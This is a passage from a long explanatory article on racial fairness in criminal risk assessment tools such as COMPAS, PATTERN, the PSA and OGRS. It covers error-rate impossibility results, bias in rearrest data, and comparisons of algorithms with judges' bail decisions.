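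The false positive rate for Black defendants is 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. Dividing one line of the calculation by the other splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, the difference in false negative rates contributes 1.38, and the difference in PPV contributes 0.85, which narrows the gap slightly. The base rates make the largest contribution, but this breakdown cannot identify a cause.

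The identity does not determine the size of the gap or require the false positive rate to be higher for Black defendants. A tool could have equal false positive rates and equally reliable labels if it missed far more Black reoffenders. Chouldechova estimated that to do this, COMPAS would have to give a low-risk label to around 70% of the Black defendants who were later rearrested, instead of 28%, which few people on either side would call an improvement.

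#### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's identity applies to a tool with two labels. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They considered three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups.** Of the people in each group with a score of 30%, for instance, 30% reoffend.
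- **Balance for the negative class.** People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

Their theorem states that a tool can meet all three conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

The core of the proof is short. Calibration means that the scores in a group add up to the number of people who reoffend. If x is the average score of those who do not reoffend and y is the average score of those who do, then

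(1 − p)x + py = p

which rearranges to

x = p / (1 − p) × (1 − y)

The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same for both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when y = 1 and x = 0. Every reoffender then scores 100% and everyone else scores zero, which means prediction is perfect.

Suppose a calibrated tool gave reoffenders an average score of 60% in both groups. At Broward County's original base rates, the average score of people who did not reoffend would then have to be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, whatever inputs or statistical method the tool used.

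When base rates are equal, some set of scores can meet all three conditions, such as one that gives everyone the same score, but a tool that distinguishes between people can still fail to meet them. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are close to perfect or the base rates are close to equal.

The result applies to human judgement as well as to formulas, so a judge whose risk estimates were calibrated would face the same conflict. One way to avoid it is to weaken the conditions. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose a looser version of calibration, called Spanning, that is compatible with equal error rates outside trivial cases. A court that adopted it would give up the full guarantee that a given score means the same thing for both groups.

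### Is a higher false positive rate unfair?

The theorem shows that people have to choose between standards of fairness, but not which one they should choose. The case for equal false positive rates is easy to see from the position of defendants who will not reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, people who do not reoffend have done nothing to warrant the higher scores. *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) adds that arrestees have a strong interest in a false positive rate that is both low and equal across groups.

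The harm is easy to calculate if a label determines a penalty. Chouldechova considered a simple rule that gives the minimum penalty to everyone with a low-risk label and the maximum to everyone with a high-risk label. Among people who do not reoffend, the average extra penalty for Black defendants is

(maximum − minimum) × (Black FPR − white FPR)

If the maximum were 12 months longer than the minimum, Black defendants who did not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who did not. Black reoffenders would also serve about 2.4 months more than white reoffenders, because COMPAS labeled a smaller share of them low risk. No court applies such a crude rule, but a similar effect will appear wherever judges treat people with higher scores more harshly, even if the scores are perfectly calibrated. This is disparate impact, in which a rule that does not mention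 a group still burdens it more heavily. If a high score brings help instead of a penalty, the same group gets more of the help.

This argument gives no reason to think that the tool treated anyone differently because of race. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, say that Angwin and colleagues gave no clear argument for calling unequal error rates discriminatory. Also, when the judge has to decide, nobody can tell which defendants will not reoffend. The judge knows only the facts on file, and of two defendants with the same facts, one may reoffend and the other may not.

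#### How the mix of risks changes the error rates

Defenders of COMPAS argue that false positive rates partly reflect how risk is spread within each group. Suppose each person's true chance of reoffending is either 20% or 60%, and a tool measures it exactly and labels everyone at 60% high risk. Groups A and B have 100 members each.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a 60% chance (high-risk label) | 50 | 25 |
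| People with a 20% chance (low-risk label) | 50 | 75 |
| Base rate | 40% | 30% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 14% |
| False negative rate | 25% | 50% |

The false positive rate is more than twice as high in group A, much as it was for Black defendants in Broward County. The tool has no flaw to fix, because its risk estimates are as accurate as possible and it applies the same cut-off to everyone. Group A has more false positives because it has more people with a 60% risk of reoffending, and four in ten of them do not reoffend.

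The false positive rate can also change without any change in how the tool labels people. Suppose police begin arresting more people from group A for trivial offences, which brings 100 more defendants before the court, each with a 20% chance of reoffending. The tool labels them all low risk, and 80 do not reoffend. Group A's false positive rate falls from 20 in 60 (33%) to 20 in 140 (14%), the same as group B's, so the tool now passes ProPublica's test.

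This is a serious objection to using equal false positive rates as the definition of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that equal rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure, and that there is no reason to equalise them for their own sake. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) grants that people may understandably read unequal error rates as a sign of a badly designed algorithm or bad data, but warns that the measure has deep statistical limitations. *This Thing Called Fairness* notes that if the rates were equalised, the same score would have to mean different things for Black and white defendants.

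#### Why calibration is not enough either

Unlike the invented tool, which uses every person's true risk, COMPAS can only estimate risk. Its AUC is about 0.7, so it often ranks people in the wrong order, and the developers' choice of inputs affects whose risk it gets wrong.

Calibration does not rule out unfair choices of inputs. A tool could study each white defendant's record in detail but give every Black defendant the same score of 51%, the group's average in ProPublica's original data. The tool would be calibrated, since about 51% of the Black defendants would have a new arrest. But a Black defendant with a spotless record would get no credit for it, and a cut-off of 50% would label every Black defendant high risk. The statistician Sharad Goel, who criticises equal error rates as a standard, wrote in the summary of a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel’s two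 talks at Columbia next week)* that calibration is generally desirable but "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

Some philosophers doubt that fairness requires calibration. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, observes that people do not usually think a hiring process is unfairly biased merely because it lacks calibration, and finds it hard to see why algorithms should be different. People also disagree about how far invented cases apply to real tools. The philosopher Brian Hedden used an example of people with coins to argue that most statistical tests of fairness are unnecessary. According to a Montreal AI Ethics Institute page on the dispute, his critics accept that the tests are not necessary for every system, but argue that they remain relevant to many systems in use and may be necessary for some. The same reply applies to the invented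 groups A and B, because their tool has information that no real tool has.

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, takes a position between the two camps. She compares the ratio of false positives to false negatives across groups. In the corrected Broward data, COMPAS made 805 false positives and 375 false negatives among Black defendants, or about 2.1 to 1. Among white defendants, it made 349 false positives and 314 false negatives, or about 1.1 to 1. If a court regards detaining a harmless person as a certain number of times worse than releasing a dangerous one, it is odd for this ratio to depend on race.

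Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfair in itself. That seems right, because groups A and B also have unequal ratios (2 to 1 and 0.67 to 1) under a tool with no fault. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, she also argues that calibration, or equal predictive accuracy, bears on what a judge ought to believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is usually about what the judge does. A score of 8 may justify the same belief about two people without settling whether either should be in jail.

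Her approach also suggests making the tools more accurate, which neither side need oppose. The closer a tool comes to perfect prediction, the fewer innocent people in either group it labels high risk, and the less the two standards conflict. But risk tools have not become much more accurate as their formulas have become more elaborate.

### If rearrest is a biased measure

Almost every figure in this dispute is based on rearrests. Flores and colleagues attribute higher scores to "true differences in the likelihood of recidivism", but they measured differences in arrests. Chouldechova named the reliance on arrests as a main limitation of her own analysis.

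Fogliato and colleagues tested how much this matters by considering hidden recidivists, people who reoffend but are not arrested again. They used α for the share of all white defendants who are hidden recidivists, beyond any such share among Black defendants. They examined how large α would have to be to overturn each conclusion about COMPAS, but did not try to estimate its actual value.

COMPAS's calibration is sensitive to α. If α is 4%, COMPAS could fail a standard statistical test of calibration, depending on which white defendants are the hidden recidivists. If α is about 7%, it would fail regardless of which ones they are. White defendants would then be more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with the same score, so COMPAS would overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants'.

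The result of a second test, which compares the groups at each score from 1 to 10, is even easier to overturn. Twenty hidden recidivists would be enough if they all had a score of 8, where the recorded gap was already largest, though that worst case is unlikely. When the researchers limited the hidden share to about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score, 30 people spread over scores of 6, 7 and 8 were enough. For comparison, ProPublica's data contain more than 2,000 white defendants.

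The gap in false positive rates is much more robust. In the earlier scenario of equal reoffending rates, α is 12%. Applying the researchers' formulas to ProPublica's original counts then gives white defendants a false positive rate between 5% and 29%, depending on which of them are the hidden recidivists. That whole range is well below the 44.8% for Black defendants. The false negative rate for white defendants would be between 37% and 60%, above the 28.0% for Black defendants.

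This limits how far the impossibility results can justify the gap. Because the base rates are equal in this scenario, Chouldechova's identity implies that the gap comes from differences in how accurately the labels predict reoffending for the two groups, which is the kind of bias that Northpointe's figures seemed to rule out. Critics don't need to assume equal rates, though, since Black and white defendants might really reoffend at different rates, with arrests exaggerating the difference.

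Biased arrests can also make an unbiased tool look biased. Fogliato and colleagues built a tool from the records of people sentenced in Pennsylvania between 2004 and 2006. Judged by rearrests, it overstated white people's risk compared with Black people's. But if the share of reoffenders who escaped arrest was just 6.9 percentage points higher among white people than among Black people, the tool could have been calibrated for actual offending. Correcting it to match the arrest records might then have introduced a bias against Black people.

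The values of α that would change the verdict on COMPAS are probably realistic for drug offences, but the evidence for violent crime is mixed. In ProPublica's original data, 39.4% of white defendants had a new arrest. An α of 7% would mean that 46.4% of them reoffended, so a white reoffender's chance of rearrest would be about 15% lower than a Black reoffender's. The real difference is probably larger for drug offences, at about 40% in the survey that Mitchell and Caudy analysed. For violent crime, only one of the two comparisons with victims' accounts, the one for 2018, implies a difference large enough to change the verdict.

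The answer for Broward County therefore depends on what the new arrests were for and how local police made them. ProPublica counted misdemeanours as well as serious crimes, so a racial difference in the chance of arrest is more likely. But the national figures may not apply to Broward County in 2013 to 2016, and neither ProPublica nor its critics measured how often Black and white reoffenders there avoided arrest.

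## What have checks of other tools found?

Like COMPAS, most of the American tools that researchers have checked give Black people higher average scores than white people. Whether those scores are too high depends on the tool, the place and the outcome. PATTERN, the federal prison tool, overstates Black men's chance of any new arrest compared with white men's, but understates their chance of an arrest for violence. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) slightly overstates Black defendants' risk in Kentucky and understates it in Chicago. In England and Wales, the average OGRS score is no higher for Black people than for white people.

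People who argue about these tools often run together three different findings:

- A group has a higher average score than another group.
- The scores overstate a group's recorded reoffending, so its members reoffend less often than other people with the same score.
- The tool is less accurate within a group, meaning that it is worse at ranking the group's members by risk (a lower AUC).

A tool can give one group higher average scores, overstate one group's risk, or rank people by risk more accurately in one group, and any of these can occur without the others. Among women leaving federal prisons, the average PATTERN score for general reoffending was 20.5 points for Black women and 20.3 for white women, but only 27% of the Black women reoffended within three years, compared with 34% of the white women. The tool therefore overstated Black women's risk, although it ranked both groups about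 equally well, with an AUC of 0.78 for each.

### The samples and the test

The PATTERN figures come from the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024), the fourth in a series that federal law requires and apparently the latest. The tool has four formulas, which predict general and violent reoffending separately for men and women. Prisoners rated minimum or low risk on both formulas for their sex can earn 15 days of credit towards early release for every 30 days in approved programmes, while others can earn 10. The people in the review left prison before PATTERN came into use in 2020. Researchers calculated their scores afterwards, so the scores cannot have influenced what happened to them.

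Federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) for people under supervision after a conviction. Jennifer Skeem and Christopher Lowenkamp tested it in *Risk, Race, and Recidivism* (2016). Lowenkamp worked for the court office that had built the PCRA, and he also co-wrote the 2016 defence of COMPAS.

In *Investigating Algorithmic Risk and Race* (2021), Hamilton examined the PSA's scale for new arrests in Kentucky and in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago. The released defendants in the data were 83% white in Kentucky and 82% Black in Cook County. For England and Wales, the main source is the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024), which checked OGRS, the OASys formulas and several related tools.

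| Tool | People in the sample | What counted as reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| PATTERN | 40,293 people released from federal prison, October 2018 to September 2019 | New arrest or return to federal custody within three years; separately, a new arrest for violence |
| PCRA | 34,794 people under federal supervision | New arrest |
| PSA, Cook County | About 36,300 defendants released before trial, 2016 to 2018 | New arrest |
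| PSA, Kentucky | 161,330 defendants released before trial, 2013 to 2014 | New arrest |
| OGRS and related tools | 81,258 cases that began between July and December 2018 | Proven reoffending within two years |

The three American studies share a test that psychologists developed for exams and aptitude tests. It fits an equation such as

log-odds of reoffending = a + b × score + c × group

where "group" is 1 for a Black person and 0 for a white person. If c is zero, a given score means the same for both groups. If c is negative, Black people reoffend less often than white people with the same score, so the tool overstates their risk relative to white people's. A positive c means that the tool understates it. A further version of the equation adds a term for score × group, which shows whether the gap changes between low and high scores.

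The test for bias compares groups with each other, so a tool that overstates everyone's risk equally can pass it. The test also relies on the arrest records without checking them. The British tables instead compare each group's average predicted rate with its own recorded rate.

### How much of the gap in scores comes from criminal history?

PATTERN's general formula scores men from −22 to 109 points. At their last assessment, Black men averaged 42.8 points and white men 29.8. The tool labelled 59% of Black men and 38% of white men medium or high risk. Native American men had the highest average score, 45.6, and Asian men the lowest, 22.9.

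Skeem and Lowenkamp found that, on average, Black people scored about a third of a standard deviation higher than white people on the PCRA. That gap is smaller than the one for men on PATTERN, which is about 0.6 of a standard deviation. If PCRA scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black person would score higher than a randomly chosen white person about 60% of the time.

Skeem and Lowenkamp attributed about two-thirds of the PCRA gap to criminal history and the rest to the tool's other topics, which include work, drug use and attitudes. They stress that sentencing guidelines already count criminal history, so a judge who ignored the PCRA would still be using the factor that accounts for most of the gap.

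PATTERN's published scoring guide allows a similar calculation. A man can get up to 40 points for criminal history and up to 35 for being young. Multiplying the points for each category by the share of men in it gives an average of 23.1 criminal history points for Black men and 16.5 for white men. That 6.6-point difference is half of the 13-point gap. Another 4.1 points come from age, because the Black men were younger when they left prison. Past violence and escapes add about 1 point, and a current conviction for violence adds 0.8. Schooling and refusal to pay restitution or support for dependents together add about 0.3.

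These calculations show where the gap arises, but not whether it is fair. Skeem and Lowenkamp argue that criminal history is not a proxy for race, because it accounts for the link between race and later arrest. But over-policing could produce the same result, since it adds to people's records and raises their chance of a new arrest.

Hamilton checked the PSA against a rule of thumb from American employment law, which treats a selection rate for one group below 80% of another's as a sign of disparate impact. Among released defendants in Cook County, the PSA labeled 29.9% of Black defendants and 48.4% of white defendants low risk, a ratio of 62%. In Kentucky the ratio was 72%. Judges' choices about whom to release do not explain the Cook County result, because the ratio was 58% when Hamilton included defendants who stayed in jail.

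This pattern does not hold in England and Wales, where the average chance of reoffending predicted by OGRS3 was 51.8% for Black people and 52.8% for white people. The comparison covers only people already in the justice system, so it does not show whether unequal policing brought more Black people into that system.

### Do the scores overstate some groups' reoffending?

The PCRA passed this test. Skeem and Lowenkamp found that a given score meant essentially the same chance of arrest for Black and white people. PATTERN failed the test. The table, calculated from the review's counts, shows the share of men with each label on its general formula who reoffended within three years.

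| PATTERN label | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

With the score held constant, Black men were on average 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men, Hispanic men 4.3 points less likely and Asian men 9.3 points less likely. Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. The results for women were similar. Black women were 7.9 points less likely to reoffend, Hispanic women 4.4 points less likely and Native American women 11.1 points more likely.

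Native American men labelled low risk reoffended about as often as Black men labelled medium risk, although only the low label can qualify a prisoner for extra credit. The reason is unclear. The review counts returns to federal custody as reoffending and does not separate those that followed a crime from those that followed a breach of release conditions.

Both PATTERN and COMPAS have a false positive rate about twice as high for Black people as for white people. Among men who did not reoffend, PATTERN labelled 41% of Black men and 19% of white men medium or high risk. PATTERN's results are harder to defend than those of COMPAS because its medium and high labels were also less reliable for Black men. Of the men with those labels, 66% of Black men and 72% of white men reoffended. COMPAS's defenders could point out that its higher-risk label was at least as reliable for Black defendants as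 for white defendants.

Chouldechova's equation, which links the error rates to the base rates, shows how much this matters. The ratio between the two false positive rates is 2.14, which splits into three factors:

1.32 (base rates) × 1.32 (reliability of the label) × 1.23 (share of reoffenders who get the label) = 2.14

The difference in reliability slightly narrowed the gap in false positives with COMPAS, but with PATTERN it widens the gap as much as the difference in base rates does.

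The National Institute of Justice calls this kind of unequal prediction a form of racial bias and the leading concern about PATTERN. The problem has grown for Black prisoners. The tool overstated Black women's risk by 6.9 points for those released in fiscal year 2018 and by 7.9 points for those released a year later. Changing arrest rates may have contributed to the increase, but the formula already overstated Black women's risk in the data used to build it.

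#### Violent rearrest reverses the result

Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely to have a new arrest than white men with the same score on the formula for violent reoffending. Among men labeled high risk for violence, 43% of Black men and 32% of white men had a new violent arrest. Black men's scores were therefore too low for violence relative to white men's, although they were too high for general reoffending.

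Using rearrest as the outcome also affects how to read these numbers. If over-policing inflates Black men's recorded rearrests, the general formula overstates their actual offending by more than 6.6 points. Over-policing affects violent arrests less, but PATTERN counts weapons offences as violent, and arrests for those depend more on patrols. Part of the 4.9-point understatement could reflect policing, though nobody has measured how much.

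#### One formula in Cook County and Kentucky

The PSA gives the same points for the same facts everywhere, yet Hamilton found errors in opposite directions.

| Released defendants | Low label | Medium label | High label | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cook County, white | 8.6% | 16.1% | 23.5% | 13.2% |
| Cook County, Black | 14.2% | 21.5% | 25.8% | 19.9% |
| Kentucky, white | 6.2% | 13.0% | 21.7% | 10.7% |
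| Kentucky, Black | 5.3% | 11.9% | 21.0% | 11.1% |

If Black defendants in Cook County had been rearrested at the same rate as white defendants with the same label, 14.8% of them would have been rearrested instead of 19.9%. In Kentucky, the figure would have been 12.1% instead of 11.1%. Relative to white defendants, the PSA's labels therefore understated Black defendants' recorded risk by about five percentage points in Cook County and overstated it by about one point in Kentucky.

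In Cook County, Black defendants had higher recorded rates of new arrests than white defendants at every label, although the difference at the high label was not statistically significant. These rates do not support Hamilton's interpretation that the narrowing gap shows the medium and high labels overestimated Black defendants' risk.

In Kentucky, Black and white defendants had almost the same rearrest rate, yet the PSA labelled as high risk 14.4% of the Black defendants who were not rearrested, compared with 8.7% of the white ones. A difference in base rates, the usual explanation for COMPAS's gap, cannot account for much of this gap in false positives.

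Rearrest data cannot show why the two places differ. Black defendants in Cook County may have committed more offences while on release than white defendants with the same label, or police there may have been more likely to arrest them for the same conduct. Adjusting the tool to local data in Cook County would raise Black defendants' predicted risk, which would make the tool less fair if the extra arrests came from heavier policing.

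#### England and Wales

The British results also vary by type of reoffending. In the table, the predictions for any reoffending come from OGRS3, and those for violence come from a formula in the newer OGRS4. The predictions for serious offences (serious violence and sexual offences) come from the Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR) tool.

| | Any reoffending, predicted / recorded | Violence, predicted / recorded | Serious offences, predicted / recorded |
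|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.8% / 48.9% | 35.8% / 30.8% | 1.9% / 2.2% |
| Black | 51.8% / 49.0% | 33.7% / 27.0% | 1.8% / 3.2% |
| Asian | 43.3% / 39.8% | 26.2% / 20.7% | 1.3% / 1.9% |
| Mixed | 57.2% / 53.5% | 39.4% / 33.0% | 2.2% / 3.9% |

OGRS3 overestimated reoffending in every group, by slightly less for Black people than for white people. The two-year follow-up overlapped with the pandemic, when crime fell and courts closed, which may explain part of the general overestimate. The violence formula overestimated Black people's risk by 6.7 percentage points and white people's by 5.0. For serious offences, Black people's recorded rate was about 1.4 percentage points higher than predicted, a large error relative to a prediction of only 1.8%.

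The Ministry of Justice also tested the OASys formulas, which use answers from the questionnaire as well as a person's age and record. Among the roughly 42,000 people with the necessary answers, the updated OASys formula predicted that 37.0% would reoffend violently, and 36.7% did. The OGRS4 formula predicted 40.3% for a nearly identical group. The formula that used the questionnaire was therefore better calibrated, at least for the group as a whole.

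### Is the ranking less accurate for some groups?

PATTERN's general formula for men has an AUC of 0.80 for white men, 0.77 for Hispanic men, 0.75 for Black men and 0.73 for Native American men. The violence formula has a similar gap, with 0.79 for white men and 0.74 for Black men.

Part of the difference may come from the mix of people rather than from the formula. White men's scores were more spread out, and 20% of them had a minimum-risk label, compared with 4% of Black men. A group with more people at the extremes is easier to rank. But the formula for violence among women had a higher AUC for Black women (0.81) than for white women (0.71), although fewer than 100 women in each group had a new violent arrest.

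PATTERN's low accuracy for Native American prisoners matters in practice because the tool also understates their risk. Among men it placed in the minimum or low categories for general reoffending, only 47% of Native Americans avoided reoffending, compared with 73% overall. The 2018 Supreme Court of Canada case *Ewert v. Canada* also concerned whether such tools work well enough for Indigenous prisoners.

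The PSA was less accurate than PATTERN in both places that Hamilton studied. In Cook County its AUC was 0.61 for white defendants and 0.56 for Black defendants, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In Kentucky it was 0.63 for white defendants and 0.64 for Black defendants. Hamilton calculated these figures from the three labels instead of the full scores, which discards some information and probably lowers the AUCs a little. But she used the same method for both races, so the method is unlikely to explain the gap in Cook County.

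Ministry of Justice research from before the 2024 revalidation had already found that the OASys predictors used in England and Wales ranked white people more accurately than Asian, Black or mixed-ethnicity people. Statewatch drew attention to this research in 2025. After the ministry's researchers allowed for differences in the groups' mix of risks, accuracy was still lower for Black and mixed-ethnicity people in predictions of violence, and for all the minority groups in predictions of non-violent reoffending.

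## Are the algorithm's predictions less biased than a judge's own?

An algorithm usually predicts reoffending at least as well as an unaided person, and sometimes much better. But better predictions do not guarantee a smaller racial gap. Economists who studied bail in New York City found that judges released white defendants more often than Black defendants who were equally likely to miss court or be rearrested. The gap was roughly 5 percentage points for the judges and 8 for an algorithm tested on the same cases. By other measures, the algorithm did better than the judges.

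### Racial bias in judges' own decisions

New York judges released 76.7% of white defendants and 69.5% of Black defendants before trial between November 2008 and November 2013. The difference alone does not prove bias, because one group may have been riskier. The outcomes of the released defendants do not establish whether the judges were biased either, because the judges chose whom to release.

Court schedules make it possible to avoid this problem. In New York, bail judges rotate through shifts, so the judge a defendant faces depends mostly on the time and place of the arrest. Strict and lenient judges therefore see much the same mix of people, and any difference in their results comes from the judges.

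Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, used chance assignment of this kind in Miami and Philadelphia to study "marginal" defendants, the ones a lenient judge would release and a strict judge would not. An unbiased judge releases people up to the same level of risk whatever their race, so marginal Black and white defendants should misbehave at the same rate. In this invented example, each judge sees 100 defendants of each race:

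| | Strict judge releases | New arrests | Lenient judge releases | New arrests | New arrests among the 10 extra releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 70 | 14 | 80 | 18 | 4 (40%) |
| Black | 60 | 12 | 70 | 14 | 2 (20%) |

The lenient judge releases white defendants with up to a 40% risk of rearrest, but Black defendants with only up to a 20% risk. Among the people this judge releases, the overall rearrest rates are 22.5% for white defendants and 20% for Black defendants, so comparing those rates would reveal little of the difference in treatment.

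Real judges showed bias against Black defendants on this test. In an early draft by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, the rearrest rate of marginal white defendants was 19.8 percentage points higher than that of marginal Black defendants. This difference applies to borderline cases, not to the average defendant. Bias was substantially greater among inexperienced and part-time judges, and in the 2017 version of the study, they found it among both Black and white judges. They think the bias most likely comes from overestimating how dangerous Black defendants are, rather than from hostility. If so, an accurate formula might correct the error.

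The test assumes that a lenient judge would release everyone a strict judge would, an assumption that other economists have questioned. Over-policing is less of a threat to the result, because if police were quicker to rearrest Black defendants for the same conduct, the records would understate the difference between the two marginal groups.

#### Comparing people with the same potential for misconduct

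A judge can pass the test on marginal defendants and still treat people unequally, through what economists call statistical discrimination. For example, a judge might know little about each defendant but believe, correctly, that one group misses court more often. He might then hold everyone to the same risk limit and still jail many reliable people from that group because of the group's average.

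Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, therefore used a broader measure, which compares the release rates of Black and white defendants who would behave the same way if released. Nobody can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved, but the average rate of misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest, can be estimated. If one judge released everybody, that judge's cases would show the true rate. No judge does, so the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate of the people that judge released, separately by race, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. In the most flexible version, they estimated that 34.6% of white defendants and 43.6% of Black defendants would have missed court or had a new arrest if everyone had been released.

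That difference in risk explains only about a third of the gap in release rates. The other two-thirds, roughly 5 percentage points, comes from judges treating people with the same potential for misconduct differently. In an earlier version of the paper, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull attributed this to both racial bias and statistical discrimination. Judges also seemed to have less precise information about the risk of individual Black defendants, which would lead them to rely more on group averages.

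A more familiar method is to compare defendants who look alike on every recorded fact, but this can hide part of the problem. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York. Officers frisked 44% of the white people they stopped and 57% of the Black people. Adjusting for everything on the officers' forms shrank the gap to between 3 and 4 percentage points, but among people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon, it was about 15 points. Officers recorded some reasons, such as "furtive movements", more often for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though those reasons did little to predict who had a weapon. Adjusting for them therefore hid the disparity that came from frisking people for those reasons. Adjustment could hide disparities in a bail judge's decisions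 or a risk tool's predictions in the same way.

### Who predicts reoffending more accurately?

*The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) casts doubt on the claim that formulas predict better than people. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online, with no legal experience required, and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. Each description gave the defendant's sex, age, current charge and numbers of earlier adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. They were right 62% of the time on average, compared with 65% for COMPAS. A simple formula using only age and the number of earlier convictions did about as well as COMPAS.

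The participants' errors also had a racial pattern similar to COMPAS's, even though the descriptions did not mention race. When Dressel and Farid took the majority answer for each defendant, the false positive rate was 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants. COMPAS's rates on the same cases were 40% and 25%. People who see only a defendant's age, charge and criminal record can reproduce most of the gap because criminal record is correlated with race.

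Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that the experiment had made the task too easy. Participants saw only a few facts, nearly all useful, and learned after every answer whether they were right, whereas a judge reads a thick file and may never find out what happened to the defendant. Lin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 645 people, who together made 32,250 predictions. They told participants what share of defendants reoffended and paid them for accuracy, but gave only some of them feedback.

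| Outcome to predict (Broward County) | People without feedback | People with feedback | COMPAS | Researchers' own formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 62% right | 64% right | 65% right | 68% right |
| New violent arrest | 60% right | 83% right | 89% right | 89% right |

The first row confirms Dressel and Farid's result. In the second, people without feedback did much worse than COMPAS because they kept predicting violence, although only 11% of the defendants were later arrested for it. But COMPAS's 89% accuracy is no better than what someone would get by predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence.

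A fairer test is how well people can rank defendants by risk. Lin and colleagues tested this using records of people assessed with the LSI-R. Some participants saw short descriptions, and others saw longer ones with a sentence on each of ten risk factors. With the short descriptions, participants ranked defendants about as well as a formula given the same facts. With the longer ones, the formula improved but participants hardly did. In one group of probationers, the half that participants rated riskiest included 58% of those who were later incarcerated again, compared with the 50% expected from random selection. The half rated riskiest by the LSI-R included 74%, and the half rated riskiest by the researchers' own formula included 80%.

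Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study contested these conclusions. The participants in both experiments were also not judges, who have experience and can question lawyers. But experience may not help much without feedback, and Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which formulas also predicted better than judges and correctional officers. Their experiment is weaker evidence about bias than about accuracy, because they did not compare errors by race. It does suggest that people predicting on their own overestimate risk when reoffending is rare, so a court that relied on such predictions would jail too many people of every race.

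### The New York simulation

The most influential comparison with real judges is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues. Two of its five writers, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, had also helped prove the theorem that calibration and equal error rates conflict. The study used about 758,000 New York bail cases from 2008 to 2013 to examine what would have happened if an algorithm had decided whom to jail.

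The researchers first trained an algorithm on data from defendants whom judges had released. It combined many small decision trees to predict whether a person would miss court, using age, current charge and criminal record but not race. They chose missed court dates because New York law required judges to consider only the risk of flight. The paper uses "crime" as shorthand for missing court, which is easy to misread.

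They then compared the algorithm's predictions with judges' decisions in cases it had not been trained on. Judges released nearly half of the defendants the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. Judges were evidently treating many high-risk people as if they were low-risk.

That alone does not prove the algorithm would do better overall, because of the selective labels problem. Researchers can work out what would have happened if someone the judge released had been jailed, but not what someone the judge jailed would have done if released. The judge may also have had a good reason that isn't in the data, such as the defendant's behavior in the courtroom.

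Comparing lenient and strict judges partly solves the problem of not knowing whether jailed defendants would have missed court. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and 15 of them miss court, while a strict judge with a similar caseload releases 80 and 12 miss court. Researchers can take the lenient judge's 90 and hypothetically jail the 10 with the highest predicted risk. If 6 of those 10 had missed court, 9 of the remaining 80 missed court, compared with 12 of the strict judge's 80. Every outcome is known because the lenient judge actually released all 90. When Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues did this with real caseloads, the algorithm was better than the stricter judges at choosing which additional defendants to jail.

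The method is limited because the lenient judge still chooses the first 10 people to jail. It tests how well an algorithm chooses additional people to jail, but not how well it would make all the decisions itself.

To estimate the effect of fully replacing judges' decisions with the algorithm's, the researchers had to assume that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded facts. They then ranked everyone by predicted risk. With as many people in jail as before, missed court dates would have fallen by up to 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. Rearrests, including those for violence, would also have fallen.

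These figures, which supporters of risk tools usually quote, depend on the assumption about jailed defendants. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that every method of estimating what these defendants would have done if released relies on assumptions that nobody can verify. The error here probably favours the algorithm, because judges may have jailed some people for good reasons missing from the data, and those people would be riskier than their records suggest. The comparison of lenient and strict judges makes it unlikely that this error explains the whole improvement, but the exact percentages are less reliable than the finding that the algorithm improves on judges' decisions.

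#### What the simulation projected for race

The paper's summary correctly says that the gains are possible while reducing racial disparities, but the predictions themselves do not produce that reduction. Jailing the people with the highest predicted risk, while keeping the jail population the same size, slightly raised the Black share of that population, from about 57% under the judges to about 60%.

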